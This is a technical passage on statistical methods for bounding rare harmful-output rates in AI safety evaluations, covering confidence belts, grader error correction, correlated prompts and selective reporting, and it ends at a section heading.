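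A count-based belt does not apply to such an estimate, because the binomial and Poisson formulas describe events that each count as one, and these weights can take any positive value. Entering 200 events in 500 trials would give an interval for the unsafe version. Rounding 0.05 events down to zero and reporting 3.00/500 would discard the information the method was designed to gain.

The size of the error also depends on the weights. If one of the 200 harmful outputs in the illustration had a weight of 1/10 instead of 1/4,000, the estimate would triple. If the sample omitted that output, the remaining data would not reveal the error. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "under-coverage", meaning that the sampling model neglects some harmful outputs, not that an interval misses the true rate too often.

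Yang and colleagues train the altered model's weights to make a chosen event more likely while keeping the importance weights stable. They tested the method on two small language models. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the smaller model, after training, 128 samples per estimate gave a typical 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish 1 in a billion from 1 in a million, but far too large to test a rate against a nearby threshold.

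An estimate of zero from such a method is not a clean run either. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next word or word fragment. For the rarest cases, importance sampling over inputs often found no suitable input and returned zero, although the true probabilities were known to be positive. Another method, which tended to overestimate, ranked behind the paper's own method when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but ahead of it when the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily.

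A team that uses these methods should test them on behaviours common enough to count directly, as Angell and colleagues did with 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. The team can give the direct count a Clopper-Pearson interval. It should report the tail estimate separately, with the spread over repeated runs of the whole procedure. It should not call that spread a 95% confidence interval unless it has checked the coverage.

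### A pre-registration entry

A pre-registration is a dated plan that a team files before the run. The example below is for the 0.1% target and a model whose rate the team expects to be near 0.03%. Such a model has a 71% chance of passing. The team specifies in the plan whether the upper limit or the Feldman-Cousins interval decides if the model passes, because with two events in 6,300 trials the upper limit is just below 0.1% but the interval ends at 0.107%.

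1. Question: Is the rate of harmful output below 0.1% for prompts from pool A, version 3?
2. Trials: We will draw 6,300 different prompts at random from the pool and generate one output for each at the deployment settings. We will not add or remove trials after grading begins.
3. Event: Any output that grader B, version 2, marks as harmful counts as one event.
4. Main result: We will report the 95% one-sided binomial upper limit, whatever the count.
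5. Decision: The model passes if this limit is below 0.1%, which requires two events or fewer.
6. Second result: We will also publish the 95% Feldman-Cousins interval, whatever the count, but will not use it for the decision.

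## Correcting for grader mistakes and repeated prompts

The intervals so far assume that the grader is always right and the trials are independent. A grader inflates the count when it flags harmless outputs and lowers it when it misses harmful ones. A run that samples the same prompt many times has fewer independent trials than outputs.

### False alarms as background

In physics, the background is the counted events that do not come from the signal, and b is their expected number. In an AI evaluation, b is the expected number of false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless outputs, b is about 3 for a run of 1,000 trials.

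From here on, k is the number of flagged outputs, while μ is still the expected number of truly harmful ones. Suppose for now that the grader misses nothing. The number of flags then follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ + b:

P(k) = (μ + b)^k × e^(−(μ + b)) / k!

The only change the Feldman-Cousins belt needs is in the best allowed μ for k flags, which becomes k − b, or zero if there are fewer flags than the b expected false alarms, because a rate of harm cannot be negative. Feldman and Cousins work through the case b = 3 and μ = 0.5 at the 90% level. The table lists the counts in the order they enter the acceptance region.

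| Flags | Probability at μ = 0.5 | Best allowed μ | Probability at best μ | R | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.9% | 1 | 19.5% | 0.966 | 18.9% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0 | 22.4% | 0.963 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0 | 22.4% | 0.826 | 59.0% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 2 | 17.5% | 0.753 | 72.2% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 0 | 14.9% | 0.708 | 82.7% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0.607 | 85.8% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 3 | 16.1% | 0.480 | 93.5% |

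The acceptance region for μ = 0.5 is 0 to 6 flags. Zero flags are added to the region before six flags, although six are more than twice as probable at that μ. A run with no flags is unlikely at μ = 0.5, but it is nearly as unlikely for a model that never produces harm, so it is weak evidence against μ = 0.5.

The next table gives the published 95% intervals for a perfect grader and for one with b = 3. The rates are for 1,000 trials.

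| Flags | Perfect grader, expected harms | b = 3, expected harms | b = 3, rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.09 | 0 to 1.63 | 0 to 0.163% |
| 1 | 0.05 to 5.14 | 0 to 2.63 | 0 to 0.263% |
| 3 | 0.82 to 8.25 | 0 to 5.25 | 0 to 0.525% |
| 6 | 2.21 to 12.75 | 0 to 9.75 | 0 to 0.975% |
| 7 | 2.58 to 13.81 | 0.29 to 10.81 | 0.029% to 1.081% |

With this grader, six flags are still compatible with a harmless model, which produces six or more in 8.4% of runs. A harmless model produces seven or more in only 3.4% of runs, so at seven flags the lower end of the interval is above zero. With three or more flags, the upper end is the perfect-grader value minus the three expected false alarms.

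### Empty intervals and the reward for a noisy grader

The usual way to allow for background is to find the upper limit on the expected total number of flags and subtract b. With no flags, the 95% limit on the total is 2.996. Subtracting b = 3 gives a number just below zero, so the interval for μ is empty and excludes every possible rate of harm, including zero. At the 90% level, the result is −0.70. The 95% central interval is also empty when there are no flags and b exceeds 3.69.

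Empty intervals are consistent with the coverage guarantee. When b = 3, a harmless model produces no flags in 5.0% of runs, and those runs are the misses that a 95% level allows. But the team knows that its own interval is one of the misses, so it has nothing useful to report. A nearly empty interval is worse because it looks like a strong finding. With b = 2.9, the upper limit after no flags is 0.096 expected harms, or a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from only 1,000 trials.

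A Feldman-Cousins interval is never empty. When there are no more flags than expected false alarms, the allowed value of μ that fits best is zero. The ratio R at μ = 0 is then 1, so the count is among the first to be added to the acceptance region for μ = 0.

Even with these intervals, a developer could apparently halve its reported bound by using a worse grader. After a run with no flags, the upper end is 0.16% with the noisy grader and 0.31% with the perfect one. At μ = 1.63, a perfect grader reports no flags in 19.6% of runs, so leaving zero out of the acceptance region would far exceed the 5% allowed for misses. With the noisy grader (b = 3), only 1.0% of runs have no flags, so zero can be left out within that 5%.

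Critics asked why expected background should lower an experiment's upper limit when that run plainly had none. Feldman and Cousins reply that these critics are treating a confidence interval as a statement about how probable each rate is. But they accept that readers need more information to judge such a result. When the count is below the expected background, they recommend also publishing the sensitivity, which is the average upper limit that the same evaluation would give for a harmless model.

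| Expected false alarms, b | Chance that a harmless model gets no flags | 95% upper end after no flags | 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.33 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1.63 | 5.36 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.54 | 6.32 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.49 | 8.13 |

The sensitivity gets worse as the grader gets worse, as readers would expect. With b = 3 and no flags, the team would report an interval of 0 to 0.16% and a sensitivity of 0.54%. The gap shows that the upper bound is tight largely because of luck.

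Feldman and Cousins also mark intervals as needing particular caution when a harmless model would have less than a 1% chance of producing so few events. The last two rows are in this group. In an AI evaluation, the most likely explanation for such a result is a wrong value of b. The grader may have raised false alarms more often on the outputs used to test it than on those of the model under evaluation. A team with such a result should check the grader's false-alarm rate before publishing any bound that depends on that rate.

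In *Another Look at Confidence Intervals*, Biller and Oser argue that the sensitivity is an unsatisfactory remedy because an expected limit is not a measurement, and nobody has explained how a reader should combine it with the actual limit. They would almost prefer an empty interval to a narrow one that looks meaningful, because an empty interval is obviously not a bound on the rate.

Their main example applies directly to AI evaluations. Suppose a team expects nine false alarms in a run and sees five flags. The ordinary 90% upper limit is 0.27 expected harms. The team then doubles the run, and the second half produces nine flags, the number expected from false alarms alone. The limit for the combined run is 2.12, or 1.06 per original run, so doubling the data has made the bound almost four times looser. The Feldman-Cousins limit for the first run is less extreme, at 2.38, but a Bayesian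 bound with a uniform prior is 3.88. The example shows why teams shouldn't rank two evaluations by their upper limits when false alarms contribute to both.

### Roe and Woodroofe's alternative

A run with no flags has no false alarms. In *Improved Probability Method for Estimating Signal in the Presence of Background*, Roe and Woodroofe argue that the expected number of false alarms is then irrelevant, and that the limit should be the same as for a perfect grader.

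Roe and Woodroofe extend the argument to other counts by noting that k flags cannot include more than k false alarms. With b = 3, one observed flag and an assumed μ of 2, the probability of at most one flag is 4.0%, and the probability of at most one false alarm is 19.9%. Given that there was at most one false alarm, the probability of at most one flag is 4.0/19.9, or 20.3%. This is no evidence against μ = 2, although the 4.0% alone seems to count strongly against it. They build the belt from conditional probabilities of this kind.

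At the 90% level with b = 3, the upper end of the interval rises from 1.08 to 2.42 when there are no flags and from 1.88 to 2.94 when there is one. With seven flags, the two methods give nearly the same result. At the 95% level, the upper end with no flags is 3.09, because the conditional probabilities become identical to those for a perfect grader.

The choice of limit mattered in a dispute over neutrinos. In 1998 the KARMEN experiment expected 2.88 background events, plus 1.0 to 1.5 signal events if an earlier result from the LSND experiment was right, but it saw no events. The Feldman-Cousins upper limit of 1.08 signal events nearly excluded the LSND result, while Roe and Woodroofe's limit of 2.42 did not.

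The Roe-Woodroofe intervals lose the coverage guarantee. Mandelkern and Schultz (2000), in *A Comment on the Roe-Woodroofe Construction of Poisson Confidence Intervals*, found that the 90% intervals cover as little as about 87% at b = 3 and 78% at b = 10. *Inference for bounded parameters* traces the problem to the conditioning. A valid conditional method must sort the possible results into separate groups, but this condition does not, because nobody observes the number of false alarms.

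Roe and Woodroofe later proposed a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior instead. In *Setting Confidence Belts*, they report that its 90% upper limit is 2.30 for any b when no outputs are flagged, but that its coverage at b = 3 still varies between about 86% and 96.6%.

Mandelkern and Schultz correct the original method by keeping its upper limits and recalculating the lower limits so that every acceptance region contains at least 90% of the probability. For six flags at b = 3, the lower limit drops from 0.42 to 0.16. The limits for counts below b do not change, so a team can get a sensible bound after no flags and still have full coverage.

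An even simpler rule is to use the Feldman-Cousins intervals for the team's value of b but never report an upper end below 3.09/N. This can't reduce coverage, because it only lengthens intervals. At b = 3, it changes only the intervals for runs with zero or one flag. After a run with no flags, a noisy grader no longer gives a tighter bound than a perfect one.

### When the false-alarm rate is itself an estimate

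All of these methods take b as known. In practice, a team estimates it by running the grader on outputs that people have confirmed to be harmless. If the grader flags 3 of 1,000 such outputs, the best estimate for a run of 1,000 trials is b = 3, but the 95% central interval for b is 0.62 to 8.77.

With seven flags in the evaluation, the Feldman-Cousins interval is 1.97 to 12.81 if b is 1, 0.29 to 10.81 if b is 3, and 0 to 8.81 if b is 5. Only the first two intervals exclude zero, so whether the team can conclude that the model has produced any real harm depends on b, which it barely knows.

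Statisticians call b a nuisance parameter, because the answer depends on it although nobody wants to estimate it for its own sake. Astronomers meet the same problem when they point a telescope at a possible source and then at empty sky nearby. Rolke describes this as the on-off problem. In an AI evaluation, the "on" count is the number of flags in the run, k, and the "off" count is the number of false alarms in the audit sample, y. If the audit is τ times as large as the run, the model is:

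k ~ Poisson(μ + b) and y ~ Poisson(τb)

Rolke and López use the profile likelihood. For each assumed μ, they find the value of b that best explains both counts:

b̂ = [k + y − (1 + τ)μ + √( (k + y − (1 + τ)μ)² + 4(1 + τ)yμ )] / [2(1 + τ)]

They then divide the probability of the data at this μ and b̂ by the highest probability of the data at any μ and b. A value of μ stays in the 95% interval if −2 times the logarithm of this ratio is at most 3.84.

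If the run has seven flags and an audit of equal size has three, then k = 7, y = 3 and τ = 1. At μ = 0 the formula gives b̂ = 5, the average of the two counts. The test value is then 1.65, which is below 3.84, so the interval includes zero harm. Its upper end is about 11.1, and the team would report 0 to 1.11%. Treating b = 3 as exact would instead give 0.03% to 1.08%.

The binomial method for comparing two models gives the same answer when applied to the run and the audit. If the model never produced harm, seven or more of the ten flags would fall in the run 17% of the time. With three false alarms in the audit, the run would need at least 12 flags to bring this probability below 2.5%. If the team knew that b was exactly 3, eight flags would be enough.

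The large-sample cut-off of 3.84 is unreliable when there are few flags. For runs with fewer flags than expected from the audit, Rolke and López switch to a limit from a joint confidence region for μ and b. They calculated the exact coverage of the combined method and found it close to the stated level, sometimes slightly below. Feldman-Cousins intervals that treated the estimate of b as exact had much worse coverage when the audit was the same size as the run, and their coverage was still below the stated 99% when the audit was twice as large as the run.

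Rolke also compares several ways to extend the Feldman-Cousins method. One is to build a joint region for μ and b and report the full range of μ in it. This protects coverage but gives longer intervals than necessary. Others average over the possible values of b or substitute the best-fitting value, and lose the strict coverage guarantee.

A larger audit helps more than a better formula. With 30 false alarms in 10,000 harmless outputs, the 95% interval for b in a run of 1,000 narrows to between 2.0 and 4.3. The audit outputs also have to resemble the ones in the evaluation, because a grader that rarely flags ordinary conversation may often flag a careful refusal that repeats the harmful request. Physicists face a similar trade-off when they estimate background from neighbouring data. Rolke and López explain that a wider region contains more events but may not behave like the region of interest.

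A team can set an upper bound on μ without knowing b by counting every flag as a real harm. The limit then applies to μ + b, which is at least as large as μ. With three flags, this gives an upper bound of 8.25 expected harms instead of 5.25. The bound is looser, but it holds for any false-alarm rate, provided that the grader misses no real harms.

### Missed harms

Let d be the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags. Papers on language-model graders call this the grader's sensitivity, which is a different quantity from the sensitivity of an evaluation described above. The expected number of flags is dμ + b, so the team must divide its limit on dμ by d to get the limit on μ. If the grader catches 80% of harmful outputs, a run of 1,000 trials with no flags gives an upper limit of 3.09/0.8 = 3.86 expected harms, or a harm rate of 0.39% instead of 0.31%.

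The detection rate is another estimate. If the grader flagged 40 of 50 outputs known to be harmful, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for d is 66% to 90%. A strict bound splits the 5% error allowance between the two unknowns:

- The 97.5% upper limit for the expected number of flags, after none, is 3.69. It is too low in at most 2.5% of evaluations.
- The 97.5% lower limit for d is 0.663. It is too high in at most 2.5% of calibrations.
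- Dividing the first by the second gives 5.57 expected harms, or 0.56%, which is too low at most 5% of the time.

This is nearly twice the rule-of-three bound for the same clean run. Physicists usually average over the uncertainty in their detection efficiency instead. *Coverage Of Confidence Intervals For Poisson Statistics In Presence Of Systematic Uncertainties* found that allowing for such uncertainties, including a 40% uncertainty in the efficiency, generally raised coverage further above the stated level.

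To measure d, a team needs a collection of known harmful outputs, which should resemble the harm that the tested model would produce. A grader that catches explicit instructions for violence may miss subtle manipulation. The team cannot easily measure d by checking random outputs that the grader passed. If people read 500 of them and find no harm, the team can only conclude from the rule of three that harm makes up less than 0.6% of the unflagged outputs, which is a weaker bound than the one it started with.

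### Correcting a language-model grader

Most large evaluations use a language model as the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of mistake with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For a false-alarm rate f and a detection rate d, it is:

corrected rate = (share of outputs flagged − f) / (d − f)

If the grader flags 7 of 1,000 trials, with a false-positive rate f of 0.3% and a detection rate d of 80%, the corrected rate is 0.50%. Lee and colleagues estimate f and d from a human-labelled calibration set, and their confidence interval allows for uncertainty in f, d and the flag rate.

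In one simulation, a judge accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. An interval that corrected for these mistakes had coverage close to 95% at 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. An interval that ignored them almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values.

Their method also suits rare harms, where a useful calibration set contains many harmful outputs but the evaluation may contain almost none. This difference biases several other corrections, including prediction-powered inference. It does not bias the Rogan-Gladen formula, as long as the grader's error rates on harmful outputs and on harmless outputs are each the same in both sets.

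The simulation varied the true rate in steps of five percentage points, so it does not test rates such as 0.1%. The interval is an adjusted Wald interval, cut off at zero. If a run has no flags and f is above zero, the corrected rate is negative, and the team would report zero.

With a small calibration set, uncertainty about the grader's error rates also dominates the result. Suppose a grader makes no mistakes on 100 harmless and 100 harmful outputs and then flags 5 of 1,000 new outputs. Lee and colleagues' formula adds one correct and one wrong grade to each calibration group, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1%, twice the share of outputs flagged. The formula's 95% interval for the rate of harm is 0 to 1.65%. Treating all five flags as real gives a Feldman-Cousins upper end of 1.13%, so the correction gives a looser upper bound here than ignoring false alarms does.

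Under their rule for dividing up the labels, the team should label about 17 harmless outputs for every harmful one when 0.7% of outputs are flagged, the false-alarm rate is 0.3% and the miss rate is 20%. Most of the uncertainty about a rare harm comes from the false-alarm rate, because even a low rate can produce as many flags as the harm does.

Lee and colleagues also ask when having people grade a random sample directly is better than using an automated grader. They compare the two approaches with the same number of human labels and assume the automated grader can score an unlimited number of test outputs. Their condition for preferring the grader implies that, if its two error rates are equal and the true rate of harmful outputs is 0.1%, its error rate must be below about 0.1%. The grader's advantage is greatest when about half of all outputs are harmful, which is far from the case in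 a rare-harm evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven language-model judges met the condition.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets can make both the corrected estimates and their intervals unstable. It also warns that a grader's error rates may differ between the models it grades, so a calibration on one model's outputs can mislead when the team applies it to another's. A team comparing an old release with a new one therefore needs labels from both.

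### Reviewing every flag

When harms are rare, the most effective correction is usually to have people read every flagged output. A run of 1,000 trials with b = 3 has a handful of flags, so the review takes little time. The team then counts confirmed harms instead of flags. If reviewers reject two of three flags, one event remains, and the team can use the ordinary interval for a perfect grader, which is 0.005% to 0.514%.

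The review also settles the dispute over runs with no flags. If the team has committed to reviewing every flag, false alarms cannot enter the final count, however many are expected. The upper end of the interval after no flags is therefore 3.09, as Roe and Woodroofe wanted, and the coverage guarantee holds. For a harmless model, the review lowers the average upper limit by 42%, from 5.36 to 3.09 expected harms.

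Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms, b falls from 3 to 0.15 rather than to zero. A harmless model would then have at least one confirmed event in 14% of runs, so a single event would not show that the model produces harm. Two events would, because a harmless model would have two or more in only 1% of runs. A single event rules out zero at the 95% level only if b is at most 0.051, which means that with three expected false alarms, reviewers can wrongly confirm at most 1.7% of them. Requiring two independent reviewers to agree can often meet that standard.

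Review removes false alarms but can't recover harmful outputs that the grader never flagged, so the team still has to divide by the detection rate, d. The team can raise d by setting the grader to flag more readily, but this also creates more false alarms for people to reject. For a fixed budget, the best setting produces as many flags as the reviewers can read carefully.

### One prompt, many samples

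Suppose the grader is perfect and the team can collect only 1,000 outputs. It can draw 1,000 prompts at random from a pool and sample each once, or draw 100 prompts and sample each ten times. Suppose also that it finds no harmful outputs in either case.

With 1,000 prompts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.30% for the pool. This limit holds even if some prompts are far more dangerous than others, because each trial uses a new randomly drawn prompt and so has the same overall probability of harm.

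With 100 prompts and ten samples each, the upper limit depends on how the risk of harm varies between prompts. If every prompt in the pool carries the same small risk, ten samples from one prompt are as informative as single samples from ten prompts, and the limit is again 0.30%. If some prompts always produce harm and the rest never do, the other nine samples from each prompt add no information after the first. The team has then in effect run 100 trials, and its upper limit is about 3%.

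Survey statisticians describe cases in between with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of samples per prompt, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two outputs for the same prompt agree. ρ is 0 if the prompt makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if the prompt fully determines it. The effective sample size is the number of outputs divided by the design effect. The table applies this to 100 prompts with ten samples each and no events.

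| Correlation, ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.65% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 3.00% |

Real models seem to lie between the extremes. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. The prompt therefore does not completely determine the outcome, and repeated sampling reveals new harm. But the probability of harm differs between prompts by many orders of magnitude, so samples from different prompts are far from interchangeable.

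### The design effect after a clean run

A team normally estimates ρ from how much the results vary between prompts. After a clean run, every prompt has the same result, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. Software that replaces this with ρ = 0 will treat all 1,000 trials as independent and report a limit of 0.30%, the lowest in the table. A team could use ρ from an earlier evaluation, but the correlation for a common behaviour such as refusal may not apply to a rare one.

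Even the right value of ρ does not determine the limit. Consider two pools that both have a ρ of about 0.5:

- In one, a few prompts produce harm half the time and all others are safe. A clean run of 100 prompts with ten samples each gives an upper limit of 1.5%.
- In the other, half of the harm comes from a few prompts that always produce it, and the rest from a small risk shared by all prompts. The same clean run gives a limit of 0.54%.

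The formula gives 1.65% for both. It describes how much the average varies, but the limit after a clean run depends on the probability of seeing no events.

A conservative rule avoids ρ by counting prompts instead of outputs. If a prompt produces harm with probability q, the chance that all ten samples are clean is (1 − q)^10, which is never more than 1 − q. The chance that 100 random prompts all stay clean is therefore at most (1 − p)^100, where p is the average rate for the pool. This makes the limit of 3.00/100, or 3%, valid however harm is distributed across prompts. If the detection rate is also uncertain, as in the earlier example, the limit rises to about 5.5%, compared with the 0.30% the team would get if it ignored both problems.

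The same rule applies to runs with events. The team counts a prompt as one event if any of its outputs was harmful. Suppose a run has 1,000 outputs from 100 prompts, and 2 of the prompts produced 11 harmful outputs between them. Treating all the outputs as independent gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8%, but two events in 100 trials give 6.2%. The share of prompts with at least one harmful output can't be lower than the share of harmful outputs, so the 6.2% limit is valid for both. For the same reason, the lower end of a two-sided interval based on prompts could be too high for the share of harmful outputs. To get a valid two-sided interval, the team can use only the first output for each prompt, which restores independent trials but discards the other outputs.

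Related prompts cause the same problem as repeated ones. If a team writes 100 prompts from ten templates, the strict rule counts ten trials, and a run with no harmful outputs gives an upper limit of 26%, which is too high to be useful. This may be too cautious, since even a paraphrase can greatly change the probability of harm. But prompts from the same template may share the feature that triggers harmful outputs, and a run without any gives the team no data to check this. If the aim is a bound for the whole pool, adding new prompts helps more than sampling the existing ones again.

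### Which rate a fixed prompt set measures

Many benchmarks use the same list of prompts every time. Longjohn and colleagues treat such a list as fixed and give each prompt its own probability of harm. Repeated sampling then measures the average of these probabilities, which is the model's rate of harmful outputs on that list.

Repeated samples count in full when estimating the average risk across a fixed list of prompts. For a given average, the chance that every output is clean is highest when all prompts carry the same risk. A clean run of 100 prompts with ten samples each therefore gives an upper limit of 0.30% for the list, however unevenly the risk is spread. If the team drew the prompts at random, the same data also give an upper limit of about 3% for the pool they came from. A report that gives only one of these limits has to state whether it applies to the list or the pool.

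Neither number is the rate in deployment. To estimate that rate, the team would have to draw prompts at random from real use or know how often users send each kind. Suppose 1% of real prompts resemble the pool and the pool's limit is 3%. Harmful responses to those prompts then make up at most 0.03% of all outputs. The team needs separate evidence for the other 99% of traffic, where even a 0.1% rate would produce more than three times as many harmful outputs. If experts picked the prompts by hand because they looked dangerous, the team can't convert the result into a deployment rate, since nobody knows how likely users are to send them.

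The riskiest prompts are a separate concern because even if 99.9% of prompts in a pool carry a risk below some threshold, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one above it. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risk in the other 70%, but both groups came from the same collection. A new type of user or a new jailbreak changes the pool, and an interval computed from the old pool does not apply to the new one.

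## Other choices made after seeing the results

A Feldman-Cousins belt prevents switching between upper limits and two-sided intervals, but its 95% guarantee is still an average over every count that one evaluation could produce, and it assumes that the number of trials, the definition of harm and the confidence level are fixed in advance. If a team changes any of these after seeing the count, hides some results or repeats others, the coverage of its published intervals can be much lower.

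### Publishing only the categories with events

Suppose a team tests a model for many kinds of harm, with 1,000 trials for each, and publishes an interval only for categories with at least one event. In one category the true expected count is 0.03, or one harmful output in about 33,000. In 97% of evaluations the count is zero, so the team does not publish the interval. That interval runs from 0 to 3.09 expected events and contains the true value. In the other 3%, the team publishes an interval that starts at 0.051 or higher, above the true value. Every interval published for this category is therefore wrong, although the method has 97% coverage over all results.

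The same happens at any expected count below 0.051. Central intervals start at 0.025 after one event, so for them it happens below 0.025.

Statisticians call the share of correct intervals among the published ones the conditional coverage. The table gives it for 95% Feldman-Cousins intervals.

| True expected count | Chance of publication | Coverage over all results | Coverage among published intervals |
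|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 0.04 | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 18.1% | 98.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.35 | 29.5% | 95.1% | 83.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 98.1% | 97.0% |

The problem is worst for the rarest harms, because almost all the correct intervals come from runs the team leaves out. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, give a parallel example from medicine, in which a scientist tests several vaccines and reports only those whose interval for the benefit lies entirely above zero. If none of the vaccines works, every interval the scientist reports is wrong.

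The simplest fix is to publish every category, including those with no events. If the team can't do that, it can build a belt from the probability of each count given at least one event, P(k) / (1 − e^(−μ)). After one event, the central version of this belt gives 0 to 5.38 expected events instead of 0.025 to 5.57. After two events, the lower end is 0.05 instead of 0.24. A single event no longer rules out a rate of zero, because every published category has at least one event. Conditional intervals require the selection rule to be known in advance, as Xu and colleagues point out, and a team that browses its outputs and then picks the interesting categories has no such rule.

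### The false coverage rate

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, proposed a weaker standard that is easier to meet. Their false coverage rate is the expected share of published intervals that miss the true value, where an evaluation that publishes nothing counts as zero. To keep this rate at or below α, the team gives each published interval the confidence level

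1 − α × (categories published / categories tested)

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) covers 45 categories of harm. If a team tested 45 categories and published three, each interval would need a confidence level of 99.67%. After one event, the central interval would run from 0.0017 to 8.67 expected events, much wider than the usual 0.025 to 5.57.

This correction does not restore conditional coverage. Suppose the expected count is 0.0005 in each of the 45 categories. When a single category has an event, its corrected interval starts at 0.00056, just above the true value, so every published interval is still wrong. The false coverage rate is only 2.2% because the other 97.8% of evaluations have no interval to publish, which does not help a reader who sees only published intervals.

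The correction also weakens as the team publishes more categories, and it disappears if the team publishes all 45. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) criticises this, because an analyst who selects as much as possible gets both more intervals and shorter ones. For safety reports this incentive is useful, since it rewards full disclosure.

The formula assumes that the categories are independent and the selection rule is suitably simple. Harm categories often overlap, since one output can contain both a threat and a slur. Without these assumptions, Benjamini and Yekutieli's method divides α by a further factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/45, about 4.4. Xu and colleagues avoid this factor by basing intervals on e-values, a measure of evidence that also solves some of the stopping problems below.

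### Many categories at once

Even if a team publishes everything, some of its intervals will probably be wrong. With 20 independent intervals that each have exactly 95% coverage, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95^20, or 36%. Intervals for counts usually do better because they overcover. If every category has an expected count of 1, the chance that all 20 Feldman-Cousins intervals are correct is 68%.

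This matters only for claims about the whole list. The 95% level still applies to a claim about one category that the team chose beforehand. A claim that all 20 rates are below their upper limits needs a correction, and the standard one, named after Bonferroni, divides α by the number of categories, M. The chance that at least one limit is too low is then at most M × α/M = α, even if the categories overlap. For a category with no events in N trials, the rule of three becomes:

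upper limit ≈ ln(M/α) / N

| Limits in the claim | Numerator at 95% | Limit for 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.30% |
| 5 | 4.61 | 0.46% |
| 20 | 5.99 | 0.60% |
| 45 | 6.80 | 0.68% |
| 180 | 8.19 | 0.82% |

The last row would cover 45 categories for each of four models, or 180 limits in total. The limit grows slowly with the number of categories, so each limit in a joint guarantee for all 180 is less than three times as high as a limit guaranteed on its own.

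Simultaneous intervals also protect against selection. According to *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019), if a set of intervals has a 95% probability of all being correct at once, its average coverage over any selected subset is also at least 95%, but the reverse does not hold.

A team might try to save trials by correcting only for the categories it calls clean, meaning those with no events. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn that this loses coverage. Suppose all 20 categories have an expected count just above 3.00. In 38% of evaluations, exactly one of them is clean. Correcting for a single category changes nothing, so the team reports a limit of 3.00, which is below the true value. With the correction for all 20, the limit would be 5.99. Colombi and colleagues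 derive a valid bound that adapts to the observed counts, but it too has to allow for the selection. They also prove that if the number of possible categories is unlimited, no useful limit fixed in advance can cover all the unseen ones. A list of clean categories therefore puts no limit on harms that the team did not list.

### Repeating a batch until it is clean

Now suppose a team runs a batch of 1,000 trials, sees some harmful outputs, blames an odd draw of prompts and runs a new batch. If the model's expected count is 3 per batch, a single batch is clean with a probability of e^(−3), or 5.0%. The chance of at least one clean batch in five tries is

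1 − (1 − 0.050)^5 ≈ 22.5%

The 95% upper limit after a clean batch is 2.996 expected events, just below the true value of 3. A team that stops at the first clean batch and reports only that one therefore has 77.5% coverage instead of 95%. Under the same stopping rule, Feldman-Cousins intervals have about 79% coverage at their weak point, an expected count just above 3.09. With no limit on the number of tries, the team will eventually get a clean batch at any true rate below 100%.

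Small test sets make it easier to get a clean result by repeating the evaluation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public safety benchmark. If repeated runs were independent, the chance of at least one clean result in five would be 98.9%.

The team can remove most of the distortion by pooling every batch. If the five batches had 3, 2, 5, 4 and 0 events, the team has 14 events in 5,000 trials. The 95% Feldman-Cousins interval is then 0.16% to 0.46%, compared with 0 to 0.31% for the last batch alone. However, the team still used the counts to decide when to stop. If it had planned at most five batches, it could restore the strict 95% guarantee by using a 99% interval, which is 0.13% to 0.53%. Each of the five possible stopping points allows a 1% chance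 of missing the true rate, so the total chance is at most 5%.

If the team retrains the model between batches, it should not pool the earlier counts with the new ones, because they describe a different model. It should evaluate the new version separately, preferably on new prompts, because retraining may have fixed the model's behavior only on the prompts that failed. The report should still disclose the earlier attempts. If none of the changes had any effect, five versions would have the same 22.5% chance of producing at least one clean batch as five reruns. A team that plans to test up to five versions can use 4.61/N instead of 3.00/N as its limit after a clean batch, which keeps the chance of reporting a wrong limit for any of them at or below 5%.

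### Stopping at the first event

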